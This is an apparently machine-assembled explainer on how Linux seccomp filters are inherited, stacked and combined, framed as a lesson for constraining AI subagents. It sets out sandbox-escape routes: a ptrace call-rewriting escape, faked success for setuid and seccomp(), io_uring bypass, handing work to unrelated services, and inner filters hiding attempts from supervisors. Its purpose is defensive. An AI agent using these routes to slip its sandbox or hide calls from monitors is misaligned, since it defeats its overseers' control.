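# How Linux seccomp filters are inherited, stacked and made permanent, and what this suggests for constraining AI subagents

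## What is a seccomp filter, and what can it decide?

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a feature of the Linux kernel that restricts what a running program can ask the kernel to do. A process attaches a small program, called a seccomp filter, to itself, and the kernel then runs that filter each time the process makes a request. Depending on the filter's verdict, the kernel might, for example, carry out the request, refuse it with an error or kill the process. *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2025), course slides by a long-serving maintainer of the Linux manual pages, lists the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the container system Docker among its users.

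A process passes its filters to every process it starts, and no process can remove one. Limits on AI agents need to work the same way when an agent starts other agents, called subagents, to do part of its task. A limit on the first agent achieves little if its subagents can act without that limit.

### Processes, threads and system calls

A process is a running program together with its memory. A thread is one line of execution inside a process. Several threads can run in one process at once, and because they share its memory, one thread can change data while another is using it.

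A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to access files, the network or other processes. Each such request is a system call. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* explains that programs mostly make these calls through wrapper functions in a library, usually the C library glibc. The wrapper copies the arguments into the processor's registers and then invokes the call. On x86-64, the usual 64-bit design for PCs and servers, one register holds the number that identifies the system call and six others hold the arguments. The kernel looks the number up in a table and runs the matching handler. According to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026), a seccomp filter runs after the call has entered the kernel and before the handler starts, so the handler never runs if the filter refuses the call.

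The two system calls that matter most here are fork and exec. Fork creates a child process as a copy of its parent. The child starts with the same memory contents, but later changes by one process do not affect the other, and the child starts with only one thread, the one that called fork (Linux man-pages, *fork(2)*). Exec replaces the program that a process is running. The process continues with a freshly initialized stack, heap and data (Linux man-pages, *execve(2)*, 2026). When a user types `whoami` in a command shell, the shell forks, and the child then execs the `whoami` program.

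### From strict mode to filters

Linux offers around 400 system calls, and most programs need only a small fraction of them. Leaving the rest available is a risk, because a bug in any of their handlers can give an attacker a way into the kernel. Kerrisk adds that a program that makes a call it should never need may have been compromised.

Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp, which arrived in Linux 2.6.12 in 2005. In this version, called "strict mode", a process could only read from and write to files it had already opened, return from a signal handler, and exit. The kernel killed the process if it made any other system call. Kerrisk (2018), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, describes the intended use as pure computation on untrusted byte code, which might arrive through a pipe or socket that the process had set up beforehand. A process had to open everything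 it needed before entering strict mode, and it could not leave afterwards.

Few ordinary programs can run under those restrictions, so Linux 3.5 added filter mode in 2012, in which the process supplies its own rules. Processes first installed filters through `prctl`, a general-purpose system call for process settings. Linux 3.17 added a dedicated `seccomp()` call with more options in 2014. Linux 5.0 added user notification, which lets a filter refer a system call to another process, the supervisor, for a response.

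### What a filter reads and what it returns

Seccomp filters use the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from 1992 and was first used to select packets from network traffic for the monitoring tool tcpdump. Filtering system calls is similar to filtering packets, since both involve testing a few values and branching on the results. The BPF machine has a 32-bit working register, the accumulator, and instructions to load a value into it, do arithmetic on it, compare it, jump and return. Jumps only go forward, so a filter cannot loop and always finishes. The kernel checks the program before accepting it and rejects any filter longer than 4,096 instructions.

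A filter also keeps no state between system calls. It cannot permit a program's first ten network connections and refuse the eleventh, because it has nowhere to store the count. Its decision depends only on a record that the kernel prepares for the current call. The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* defines four fields for this record. The right-hand column below shows roughly what they contain when a program on x86-64 opens the file `/tmp/a` for reading.

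| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | System call number | 257, the number of `openat` |
| `arch` | Architecture, which determines how to interpret the number | the code for x86-64 |
| `instruction_pointer` | Address of the machine instruction that made the call | an address in the program or a library |
| `args[6]` | Up to six arguments, as raw register values | a directory, the *address* of the text `/tmp/a`, and flags that mean "read only" |

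The record is read-only, so a filter cannot rewrite a call into a harmless one. When an argument is a plain number, the filter reads the full 64-bit register, but the kernel may use only the lower half. A rule that looks for one exact 64-bit value can therefore miss a call that differs only in the upper half and has the same effect.

The filter returns a 32-bit value. The upper half is the verdict, which the manual calls an "action", and the lower half carries extra data, such as an error number. The eight verdicts are listed here from most to least restrictive. This order matters when several filters apply to the same system call.

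| Verdict | Kernel constant | Effect on the calling program |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS` | The process ends at once, with all its threads. To its parent it appears to have died from the signal SIGSYS ("bad system call"). |
| Kill the thread | `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_THREAD` | Only the calling thread ends. The other threads carry on, probably in a corrupt state. |
| Trap | `SECCOMP_RET_TRAP` | The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a SIGSYS signal, which the program can catch and handle. |
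| Fail with an error | `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO` | The kernel skips the call, and the program gets an error number that the filter chose. |
| Notify a supervisor | `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` | A supervisor decides what happens. If there is none, the call fails with ENOSYS, the error for a missing function. |
| Trace | `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` | A tracer, a process attached in the way a debugger is, can let the call run, skip it or change it. If there is none, the call fails with ENOSYS. |
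| Log | `SECCOMP_RET_LOG` | The call runs, and the kernel can record it in a log. |
| Allow | `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` | The call runs. |

If a filter returns anything else, the kernel kills the process (before Linux 4.14, the thread). The practical difference for the program is whether the call returns an error or the kernel kills the program. A well-written program can handle an error and try something else, and it may never detect that a filter was the cause.

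Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not run the filters again after a tracer had changed a call, so a process with permission to trace another could escape its filters. The Linux man-pages describe this as a problem only on those older kernels, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* still describes the old behavior without limiting it to those versions.

### An eight-instruction filter

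The Linux man-pages include a complete example: a filter that blocks one system call, chosen by the user, and allows all others. In plain words, its eight instructions are:

```
0  load the architecture
1  is it the expected one?           no: jump to 7
2  load the system call number
3  is it above the upper limit?      yes: jump to 7
4  is it the number to block?        no: jump to 6
5  return "fail with error N"
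6  return "allow"
7  return "kill the process"
```

Instructions 0 and 1 check the architecture first because it determines which system call a number refers to. An x86-64 kernel can accept calls under three conventions, which don't all use the same numbering. Exec is number 59 for 64-bit programs and number 11 for older 32-bit ones, so a filter that looked only for 59 would not stop a 32-bit program from calling exec. Checking the architecture once, when the process installs the filter, isn't enough because, as Kerrisk points out, the filter lasts as long as the process, but the convention can change every time the process execs a new program.

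Instruction 2 replaces the architecture in the accumulator with the call number. Instruction 3 then tests whether that number is above a limit. The test is needed on x86-64 because one of the three conventions, x32, has the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit programs and differs only in setting one high bit of the call number. Without the test, a malicious program could set that bit, and its call would no longer match the number on the blocked list. On other architectures, the example sets the limit to the largest possible value, so the test never succeeds.

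The comparison that the user actually asked for is instruction 4. If the number matches, execution falls through to instruction 5, and the call fails with the user's error number. If it does not match, instruction 6 allows the call. Instruction 7 is reachable only from the two checks on the calling convention, and it kills the process. (The prose that introduces the example has an architecture mismatch fail with ENOSYS instead, but the code kills.)

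The example program installs this filter on itself and then execs another program, here `whoami`. The manual shows three runs, each blocking a different call by making it fail with error 99, "Cannot assign requested address". When the filter blocks exec, `whoami` never starts, and the example program reports the error. When it blocks `write`, `whoami` starts but prints nothing, because printing uses `write`. When it blocks `preadv`, which `whoami` does not use, `whoami` prints the user's name as normal.

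This filter is a deny-list, meaning it blocks the listed system calls and allows all others. That keeps the example short, but the Linux man-pages strongly recommend an allow-list instead, since a deny-list needs an update every time Linux gains a dangerous system call. Deny-lists are also easy to get wrong from the start. For instance, the C library's `fork` function makes the `clone` system call, and its `open` function has made the `openat` call since glibc version 2.26. A filter that blocks only the `fork` and `open` system calls may therefore not stop programs that use those functions. Kerrisk blocks both `open` and `openat` in a teaching example, but notes beside the code that two other calls for opening files remain available.

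### Why a filter cannot follow a pointer

In the record for `/tmp/a` above, the second argument was an address. A register can hold a number but not a file path, so the program keeps the path in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer to it. The filter receives the pointer but has no instruction for reading the memory at that address.

A filter can still restrict how a program opens files, as another of Kerrisk's examples shows. His filter reads the flags argument, a number that encodes how the file should be opened. It kills the process if the flags include file creation, makes the call fail with an error if they include write access, and otherwise allows the call. His test program opens `/tmp/a` for reading, fails to open it for writing or for both reading and writing, and is killed when it adds the creation flag. The filter would make the same decisions for a password file or any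 other file, because it can't check which file the program is opening.

The kernel deliberately prevents filters from reading memory that an argument points to, such as a file path. Suppose a filter could read the path. One thread asks to open `/tmp/a`, and the filter approves it. Before the kernel's handler reads the path, a second thread in the same process overwrites it with the path of a secret file, which the handler then opens. The Linux kernel documentation describes this check-to-use race as a common flaw in systems that intercept system calls. Filters are immune because they evaluate only the argument values themselves, which other threads cannot rewrite as they can shared memory. A supervisor that reads the target's memory before answering is still vulnerable.

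This limit has become more restrictive over time. Newer system calls such as `openat2` and `clone3` take their flags in a block of memory so that developers can add options later, but a filter can't read even the flags there. It can only allow or refuse every use of such a call. Horn (2024), in *Re*, a message to the kernel mailing list, notes that `clone3` is unavailable in containers that use Docker's default filter, while the older `clone`, which takes its flags in a register, can pass. Sarai (2024), in *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, makes a similar complaint about `openat2`, saying that system tools such as systemd have trouble using its options for safer path lookup. The limit can therefore keep programs from using calls that would have made them more secure.

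The kernel could plausibly fix this by copying the block of memory once, on entry, and giving the same copy to both the filter and the handler, so that a second thread could not change it between the two reads. Edge (2020), in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, reported that Kees Cook, a kernel developer, had proposed this for the newer calls, and that it might arrive before the end of that year. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, did not object to such calls existing but refused to have seccomp follow pointers inside the copied block. Four years later, Sarai presented a more detailed version of the plan in *seccomp × pointers*, with several parts labelled "hand-wavy". The manual page of September 2025 still lists the record's original four fields.

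### What system call filtering is for

The Linux kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a way to shrink the part of the kernel that a program can reach. It says that filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes. For rules about a program's logical behavior or where information may flow, it suggests combining seccomp with other hardening and perhaps a Linux security module, a kernel component that makes its own access decisions. Kerrisk tentatively suggests one such module, Landlock, as an answer to the pointer problem.

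For example, if a program needs to read files, its filter has to allow it to open files, and seccomp cannot then restrict which ones. Filters also don't check everything a program asks the kernel to do. Since 2019, Linux has had io_uring, an interface that lets a program put its requests in memory shared with the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each. Edge relays a warning from Jann Horn that a program can use this to open files and make network connections without passing the normal entry point, where filters run. A filter can refuse the calls that set up io_uring, but if it allows them, it cannot inspect the requests that follow.

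## How do filters reach child processes?

Linux keeps a process's seccomp filters in the kernel, out of the program's reach, and gives every new process a pointer to its creator's filters. This stops a process from escaping its filters by starting a child or loading a new program. The way these pointers work also explains why a filter doesn't apply to some processes that one might expect it to cover.

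### Filters as linked nodes

The kernel keeps each installed filter in a small structure, or node, defined in seccomp's source file, *linux/kernel/seccomp.c* (Arcangeli and Drewry). The node's ten fields include the filter program, a pointer called `prev` to the next older filter, and a reference count. Each thread has its own pointer to its newest filter, and the kernel finds the rest of the thread's filter chain by following `prev` from node to node. For each system call, the kernel normally runs every filter on the chain and applies the most restrictive result.

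Suppose a thread has one filter, F1, and installs another, F2. The kernel creates a node for F2, sets its `prev` to F1, and moves the thread's pointer from F1 to F2, leaving F1 unchanged.

After attaching a filter to a thread, the kernel never changes the filter's program, only bookkeeping such as the reference count. Mikhalitsyn, a developer who works on Linux containers, says in a conference talk that even a privileged user cannot modify a loaded filter. Many threads can therefore share one node safely. If a process could edit F1, it would change the rules for every other process that uses F1, and might loosen them.

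The kernel uses the reference count to determine when it can free a node's memory. The count includes one reference for each thread that points directly to the node, one for each newer filter whose `prev` points to it, and one for the listener if a supervisor is attached. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the node and subtracts one from the count of the next older filter, which may then reach zero as well.

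Pointers run only from threads to filters and from newer filters to older ones. F1 has a count of its users but no list of them, so the kernel cannot start at F1 and find the filters or threads that depend on it. When a process forks and the parent and child each add a filter, both new filters point to the same older one. The filters in memory therefore form a tree, although each thread's pointer leads back through only a single line of them. This is why the manual calls a thread's chain a "filter tree".

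### Fork copies a pointer

When a process forks, the kernel adds one to the reference count of the parent's newest filter and copies the parent's seccomp state, including its pointer to that filter, to the child. The kernel does not copy the filter programs themselves, so parent and child share the whole chain of filters. Because the programs cannot change, sharing them protects the child just as well as separate copies would.

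The kernel copies the parent's filters to the child while creating the process, before the child runs its first instruction, so neither the parent nor the child can prevent it.

Timing is more difficult when a process has several threads, because one thread might fork while another installs a filter for all threads. The rest of the system cannot see the new process until the kernel has almost finished creating it. If the kernel copied the seccomp state too early, the child could end up with the old filter chain while its parent had the new one. Kees Cook prevented this by having the kernel copy the state late, while holding the same lock that it needs for installing a filter. Parent and child therefore have the same seccomp state when the kernel releases the lock. Cook's code also sets the child's flag for running seccomp checks, in case the parent got its first filter after the kernel had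 copied the older flags.

The reference count also caused a problem when fork failed. If the kernel had already counted the child as a user of the filter, the count stayed one too high unless some code corrected it, and the kernel never freed the filter. kuniyu (2022), a contributor from Amazon, proposed moving the copy past the last point at which fork can fail.

A filtered process also can't create an unfiltered one by having an unfiltered process recorded as the new process's parent. The `CLONE_PARENT` flag makes the kernel record the new process as the caller's sibling instead of its child, but in the Linux kernel's source code for fork, the new process still gets its seccomp state from the caller.

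A filter can also prevent child processes by refusing the system calls that create them. The `clone` call creates either a process or a thread, depending on its flags, so a filter can read the flags and allow only threads. It must also refuse the other calls that create processes, including `clone3`, whose flags it cannot read.

### Exec leaves the pointer alone

The pointer to the filter chain is in the kernel's record of the thread, which survives exec, rather than in the program or memory that exec replaces. According to the Linux man-pages, existing filters stay in force after exec if they allow the call at all. In Arcangeli and Drewry's code, the function that detaches a thread from its filters has a comment that the kernel should call it only when the thread is exiting.

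Because filters persist across exec, a launcher can restrict programs that have no seccomp code. The launcher forks, and the child installs a filter on itself and then execs the program. But the filter must allow exec and every system call the program needs while starting up, such as those for loading libraries and reading configuration files. A program that installs its own filter after startup can use a stricter one, because it may no longer need those calls.

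### A filter added after a fork

The following example combines these rules. Process A starts without filters, and each process has a single thread. The middle columns show each process's filter chain, from newest to oldest. The last column shows what holds a reference to F1.

| Step | A's chain | B's chain | C's chain | References to F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A installs F1 | F1 | | | A |
| A forks B | F1 | F1 | | A, B |
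| B installs F2 | F1 | F2 → F1 | | A, F2 |
| B execs a new program | F1 | F2 → F1 | | A, F2 |
| A installs F3 | F3 → F1 | F2 → F1 | | F3, F2 |
| A forks C | F3 → F1 | F2 → F1 | F3 → F1 | F3, F2 |

At the end, F1 and F3 bind A and C, while F1 and F2 bind B. F3 does not bind B, even though B is A's child and was running when A installed the filter, because B received its pointer before F3 existed. When A installed F3, the kernel created a new node and changed A's pointer, but left B's chain unchanged. F2 has no effect on A for the same reason, so a child can run under restrictions that would stop its parent from working.

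A filter added after a fork therefore does not reach children that already exist. The parent cannot use `seccomp()` to add it to them, because the call acts on the caller and has no argument for naming another process. Speed is one likely reason for this design. Cook explains that normally only the thread itself reads or changes its filter pointer, so the kernel can read the pointer on every system call without taking a lock. Letting other threads update it creates race conditions that the kernel has to handle.

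If A needs to restrict B further, it can send B a request to install the new filter on itself. This works only if B complies and its existing filters still allow it to install more. Otherwise, A can kill B and fork a replacement, which inherits F3. It is safer to install every filter a child needs before forking the child.

Filters can also outlive the process that installed them. If A exits, its reference to F3 disappears, but C still points to F3, so the kernel keeps F3 and both filters still apply to C. The kernel frees F3 when C exits, but keeps F1 until B has exited too.

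### Threads in the same process

By default, a new filter applies only to the thread that installs it. The other threads in the process keep their existing chains, as B did in the example. The installing thread passes the new filter to any threads it creates later, because the kernel creates threads and processes with the same code. A program that installs its filters before starting any threads therefore applies them to every thread.

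Leaving some threads unfiltered weakens the protection considerably, because threads in a process share memory. An attacker who controls a filtered thread could overwrite data that an unfiltered thread relies on and make it issue the forbidden call. A comment in Arcangeli and Drewry's code describes threads as equivalent in trust, which is why the kernel lets one thread place another under seccomp.

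A thread can apply a new filter to every thread in its process by setting the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC` (TSYNC). The kernel first checks every other thread. If they all pass, it attaches the new filter to the caller and points the others at the caller's new chain.

A thread passes if it has no seccomp restrictions yet, or if its newest filter is anywhere in the caller's chain. In the cases below, the caller has the chain F2 → F1 and tries to add F3 to all threads.

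| Other thread's state | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No seccomp | Passes | It has no restrictions to lose. |
| F1 | Passes | F1 is on the caller's chain. |
| F2 → F1 | Passes | The two chains are the same. |
| F4 → F1 | Fails | The thread would lose F4. |
| F2 → F1, but with its own separately installed F2 | Fails | The kernel compares nodes, not programs. |
| Strict mode | Fails | A thread in strict mode cannot switch to filter mode. |

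The check is needed to ensure that every thread keeps its existing filters, because synchronization replaces a thread's pointer instead of adding to its chain. Without the check, a thread with the chain F4 → F1 would move to F3 → F2 → F1 and lose F4. The check also fails for a thread that installed its own copy of F2, even though replacing a filter with an identical one would not loosen any restrictions. To allow this case, the kernel would have to compare the two programs.

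If any thread fails the check, the kernel does not attach the new filter to any of them, including the caller. The call returns the ID of the first thread that failed, which is a positive number. Failed system calls usually return -1, so a program that checks only for that value would continue as if the filter were in place. Adding the `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC_ESRCH` flag makes the kernel return an ordinary error instead.

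TSYNC applies only within a process. It doesn't reach child processes, even if they still share most of their filters with the caller.

### Why installing a filter requires no_new_privs

Because filters survive exec, an ordinary user could use one to attack a more privileged program. Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, are marked "set-user-ID", so they run with the privileges of the file's owner, often the superuser, no matter who starts them. Such a program often does one privileged task, then calls `setuid` to switch to an ordinary user's identity before doing anything risky.

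The Linux man-pages describe how a malicious filter could interfere with this. The attack takes five steps:

1. The user installs a filter that returns the verdict "fail with an error" for `setuid`, with 0 as the error number.
2. The user execs a set-user-ID program. The program now runs as the superuser, but the filter is still attached.
3. The program calls `setuid` to give up its privileges. The kernel skips the call and returns 0.
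4. For `setuid`, a return value of 0 means success, so the program continues as if it had switched identity.
5. The program is still running as the superuser while it handles input that the user controls. It might, for instance, open a file of the user's choosing that the user has no permission to read.

The program can check the return value correctly and still be vulnerable, because the filter controls that value.

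Linux blocks this attack by requiring a thread to have the no_new_privs flag before it can install a filter. A thread sets the flag on itself with a single `prctl` call. Its children inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. Once the flag is set, exec no longer grants extra privileges. In the example, the set-user-ID program would run with the user's ordinary rights in step 2, so it would have no superuser privileges to misuse when it received the fake result in step 3.

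Alternatively, the thread can have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a capability that covers many of the superuser's administrative powers. The thread must hold it in its own user namespace, a partition of the system with separate user IDs and capabilities. If a thread has neither the flag nor the capability, the kernel rejects the filter with the error EACCES. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this requirement ensures that a filter cannot apply to child processes with more privileges than the thread that installed it.

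The `no_new_privs` flag also made it reasonable to let ordinary users install filters. The original commit message for filter mode lists this as the main new feature, and lists the separate patch that added the flag as a dependency. Because of the flag, programs such as `sudo` do not work inside a sandbox that an unprivileged process has set up this way.

Fork and thread synchronization (TSYNC) must both carry over the no_new_privs flag along with the filters. Jann Horn found a case in which TSYNC did not. If the superuser had placed a process under a permissive filter without setting the flag, a thread in that process could start a throwaway thread that set the flag on itself alone and then installed a new filter with TSYNC. The kernel applied the filter to the first thread but did not set the flag there. The first thread then had a filter of its own choosing and could still gain privileges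 through exec, which the no_new_privs requirement is meant to prevent. Horn's fix makes the kernel set the flag on every thread it synchronizes.

A similar conflict could arise during exec, which reads the no_new_privs flag when deciding whether it is safe to run a program with extra privileges. If another thread changed the flag and the filters during this check, exec might base its decision on an outdated value. The Linux kernel's exec code therefore requires a lock during the check, and a thread that uses TSYNC has to wait for the same lock.

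### Where inheritance stops

A process passes its filters to another process only by creating it. According to the documentation, child processes and their descendants inherit the filters. The code for fork copies them from the calling process. A filter therefore does not cover work that an existing, unrelated service does at the process's request.

In Docker, for example, a user starts a container by running a command-line client, which sends a request to a background service that arranges for the container to start. A filter that forbids exec stops the client from running another program itself, but the client can still send the request if its filter allows it to write to the connection. The container's processes do not descend from the client, so they do not inherit its filter. They may have other filters, such as Docker's default one, but these come from Docker's configuration and could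 allow calls that the client's filter forbids.

A filtered process that can write files might make the request without a network-style connection, by adding a job to the schedule of a service that runs programs at set times. When the job starts, perhaps hours later, it runs with whatever filters that service has.

Filters can block some of these routes. A filter can stop a process from creating sockets, the endpoints that programs use to communicate. It can also block only certain types of socket, because the type is passed as a plain number. It can't allow connections to some addresses and block others, because `connect` receives the address through a pointer, which filters can't follow. Blocking `connect` also doesn't affect connections that the process opened earlier or inherited from its parent.

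A sandbox that relies on filters therefore needs to control which services the process can contact and which files it can write. The services also need their own checks, because a service that verifies only the user's identity will treat a filtered process like any other program the user runs.

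## How are the verdicts of several filters combined?

The kernel applies the strictest verdict from a thread's filter chain. It stores each verdict as a number, and stricter verdicts have smaller numbers, so it only has to find the smallest.

### The algorithm

The function that combines the verdicts in Arcangeli and Drewry's code is only a few lines long. In plain words, it does this:

```
result = "allow"
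filter = the thread's newest filter
while there is a filter:
    value = what this filter returns for the call
    if the verdict in value < the verdict in result:
        result = value
        match  = this filter
    filter = the next older filter
return result and match
```

The comparison ignores the extra data in the lower half of each value. `match` records which filter supplied the result, because the kernel may need that filter's settings later.

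Every filter receives the same record of the call, and no filter can read another's verdict. A newer filter therefore cannot make exceptions to an older filter's rules.

The kernel runs every filter on the chain, even if the newest one returns "kill the process" and no other verdict could change the outcome. According to the Linux man-pages, this keeps the code simpler and makes ordinary calls slightly faster, because the kernel doesn't have to check for this rare case. The kernel does skip the filters for calls that it already knows they will all allow.

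If a thread is in filter mode but its filter pointer is missing, which should never happen, the function returns "kill the process", so a bug of this kind does not leave the thread unrestricted.

### Verdicts as numbers

The Linux kernel's header file for seccomp defines the eight values. The third column shows the upper half of each value as a signed decimal number, which is easier to compare than the full value and gives the same order.

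| Verdict | Full value | Upper half, signed | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | `0x80000000` | -32,768 | No |
| Kill the thread | `0x00000000` | 0 | No |
| Trap | `0x00030000` | 3 | No |
| Fail with an error | `0x00050000` | 5 | No |
| Notify a supervisor | `0x7fc00000` | 32,704 | The supervisor decides |
| Trace | `0x7ff00000` | 32,752 | The tracer decides |
| Log | `0x7ffc0000` | 32,764 | Yes |
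| Allow | `0x7fff0000` | 32,767 | Yes |

The numbers have to be signed because of the first row. Originally, the strictest verdict was "kill the thread", with the value 0. The Linux 3.8 version of the kernel header *linux/include/uapi/linux/seccomp.h* already describes the rule of taking the minimum but does not mention signed values. When Linux 4.14 added "kill the process", the new verdict had to rank below 0, which requires a negative number. Its value, `0x80000000`, has the highest bit set, so it is negative when the kernel reads it as signed. If the kernel read it as unsigned, it would be larger than "allow", and every other verdict would override it.

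The Linux kernel documentation is out of date on this point. It describes the kernel comparing verdicts with an older mask that drops the highest bit, which would turn both kill verdicts into 0 and make them tie. The code uses a newer mask that keeps the bit.

The gap between 5 and 32,704 leaves room for new verdicts. Linux 5.0 added "notify a supervisor" between "fail with an error" and "trace" without changing any existing value.

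A filter might also return a number that is not in the table. The kernel compares it like any other value and kills the process only if it is the smallest. For example, suppose a filter returns a value with 16 in its upper half. If all the other filters return "allow", 16 is the minimum, and the kernel kills the process. If one of them returns "fail with an error", whose value is 5, then 5 is the minimum and the call fails instead. No value can rank above "allow", because its value, 32,767, is the largest signed number that fits in 16 bits.

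### What follows from taking the minimum

Let v₁(c), v₂(c), ..., vₙ(c) be the verdicts that a thread's n filters return for a call c, written as the signed numbers above. The combined verdict is:

```
V(c) = min( v₁(c), v₂(c), ..., vₙ(c) )
```

Since "allow" is the largest value, the minimum can be "allow" only if every filter returned it. If Aᵢ is the set of calls that filter i allows outright, the set that the whole chain allows outright is the intersection:

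```
A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ ... ∩ Aₙ
```

Adding another filter replaces A, the set of allowed calls, with A ∩ Aₙ₊₁, where Aₙ₊₁ is the set the new filter allows. The result is never larger than A, so the kernel does not need to inspect the new filter to guarantee that it adds no permissions. Even a filter that returns "allow" for every call leaves A unchanged.

The same reasoning applies at every level of the table. For example, a call receives "log" or "allow", and so runs without anyone else's approval, only if every filter returned one of those two verdicts. Adding a filter therefore can't enlarge this set of calls either.

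The order of the filters does not affect the combined verdict, because a minimum is the same in any order. The kernel's own tests check this, and tests such as "kill is highest in any order" passed in a run by Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm processors. Installing the same filter twice also leaves the verdict unchanged, but it adds work for the kernel.

Later filters cannot restore a call that an earlier one blocks, so whoever writes the first filter has to allow every call that any descendant will need. For example, a launcher that starts both a web server and a backup tool needs a filter loose enough for both, and each program can then add a tighter one.

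### Three filters and five system calls

Suppose a launcher installs filter F1 and starts a program. The program adds F2 and starts a helper process, which adds F3. The helper then makes five system calls. Error 1 means "Operation not permitted" and error 13 means "Permission denied".

| System call | F3 (newest) | F2 | F1 (oldest) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | allow | allow | allow | allow |
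| `openat` | allow | allow | log | log |
| `socket` | error 1 | error 13 | allow | error 1 |
| `mount` | error 1 | allow | notify | error 1 |
| `ptrace` | allow | allow | kill the process | kill the process |

For `mount`, the result starts at 32,767. F3 returns 5, which is smaller, so the kernel keeps it. F2 returns 32,767 and F1 returns 32,704. Neither is smaller than 5, so the call fails with error 1.

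Of these five calls, F1 allows `read` and `socket` outright. F2 allows all except `socket`, and F3 allows `read`, `openat` and `ptrace`. `read` is the only call that all three allow outright. The last row shows that two newer filters cannot override an older one.

If the processes had installed the same three filters in the opposite order, only the result for `socket` would change, from error 1 to error 13.

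### Ties

F2 and F3 both return "fail with an error" for `socket`, so their verdicts tie. The kernel runs the newest filter first and replaces the current result only when the next filter's verdict is smaller. The newest of the tied filters therefore supplies the result, including its error number.

A kernel test by Cook checks this with three filters that make `read` fail with errors 11, 13 and 12, in order of installation. The test passes only if the program receives 12, which comes from the newest filter and is neither the lowest nor the highest of the three.

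A tie can affect more than the error number, because the kernel also takes two settings from the matching filter. One is a flag that requests logging of every verdict except "allow". If an outer filter with this flag and an inner filter without it both return the same error verdict, the kernel does not log the failure.

The other setting is the listener, through which a supervisor receives notifications. Suppose F1 returns "notify a supervisor" for a call but has no listener. With only F1 installed, the call fails with ENOSYS. The process then adds F2, which returns the same verdict and has a listener. The kernel resolves the tie in favor of F2 and notifies its supervisor, which can let the call run. The combined verdict is still "notify", but a call that used to fail can now succeed.

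This is an exception to the idea that adding a filter never loosens anything. The set of calls allowed outright has not grown, but the formula doesn't cover what a supervisor decides. Mikhalitsyn describes the case in his 2026 talk and reports that Sarai and Cook agreed it looked like a bug. He planned to fix it in a separate patch, assuming that probably no program relies on it.

If the two filters are installed in the opposite order, the supervisor gets no notifications. The newer filter takes precedence when the verdicts tie, but it has no listener, so the call fails with ENOSYS.

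### What "most restrictive" means

The ranking partly follows how much access each verdict gives. The four verdicts that never run the call come first, then the two that leave the decision to another process, then the two that always run it. Within each group, the order is more of a convention. For example, "trap" ranks as stricter than "fail with an error", although neither runs the call. "Trap" gives the program more control in one way, because the program can catch the signal and choose its own return value.

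A developer of gVisor, Google's system for running containers on a separate application kernel, wanted a supervisor to receive notifications even when another filter blocks the call. Mikhalitsyn suggests adding a second notify verdict to the ranking, with a number that makes it stricter than "trap". He argues that this would be safe if the supervisor could only respond in place of the kernel and never let the original call run.

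A filter that returns "fail with an error" also chooses the error number. The kernel caps this number at 4,095 but allows 0, which can make a skipped call look like a success, as in the earlier attack on `setuid`.

When the verdicts of several filters tie in priority, the kernel uses the newest filter's verdict. If an outer filter refuses a call with "Operation not permitted" and an inner (newer) filter returns error 0 for the same call, the call appears to the program to have succeeded. The program gains no access, but it no longer learns that the call was refused.

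An inner filter could even fake success for `seccomp()` itself. Suppose a process installs a filter that blocks `seccomp()` but returns error 0, then execs a program that normally sandboxes itself. The program tries to install its own filter, receives 0, and goes on to handle untrusted data without that filter's protection. Checking its seccomp mode would not reveal the problem, because the first filter already put the process in filter mode.

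In this example, the chain still allows only what it allowed before. But while programs use most system calls to request something, they use a few, such as `setuid` and `seccomp()`, to give up power. Skipping one of those calls can leave a program with more power than if it had run. The minimum rule guarantees that no extra calls run, but running fewer calls isn't always safer.

### How an inner filter can hide attempts

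An inner filter can also stop an outer one from reporting a call. In the table above, F1 returns "notify a supervisor" for `mount`, but F3 makes the call fail with an error. The error verdict is smaller, so the supervisor is not notified. According to the Linux man-pages, neither a supervisor nor a tracer is notified if another filter returns a stricter verdict.

Logging has the same weakness. If F3 had returned an error for `openat`, that verdict would have replaced F1's "log". The kernel would have recorded the failure only if F3 had the logging flag.

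A child can therefore hide an attempt from its supervisor without gaining access, since the hidden call never runs. This does no harm if the supervisor exists only to prevent calls, but it matters when the attempts are useful information, such as signs that an attacker has taken over a program. A child could add a filter that makes suspicious calls fail quietly and then exec another program, and the supervisor would not find out what that program had tried to do.

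An outer filter can prevent this in two ways. One is to return "kill the process" for calls that must never go unnoticed. No inner verdict can override it, the kernel logs the event by default without the flag, and the parent can tell that its child died from SIGSYS. The drawback is that one harmless but unexpected call ends the process.

The other way is to block `seccomp()` and the equivalent `prctl` operation so that the child cannot add filters. This preserves the outer filter's notifications and logs, but prevents programs from sandboxing themselves more tightly.

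An inner "notify" verdict is more dangerous than an inner error because it can override an outer "trace" verdict and still let the call run. Suppose a tracer would have refused a call, but a newer filter returns "notify" and its supervisor tells the kernel to continue the call. The kernel then runs it without consulting the tracer. As with the tie between two notify filters, the combined verdict is no looser, but a different process makes the decision.

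### Is the call that was checked the call that runs?

The combined verdict applies to the call as it was when the filters ran. If another process can change the call afterwards, the kernel may run a call that the filters never checked.

Before Linux 4.8, a tracer could do this through the `ptrace` system call, by rewriting a call's number and arguments after the filters had run. Suppose a filter blocked `mount` but allowed `ptrace` and `getpid`, a harmless call that returns the process's ID. A filtered process could escape in four steps:

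1. It forks a child, which inherits the filter, and attaches to it as a tracer.
2. The child calls `getpid`, and the filter allows it.
3. The tracer changes the call number from `getpid` to `mount`.
4. The kernel runs `mount`.

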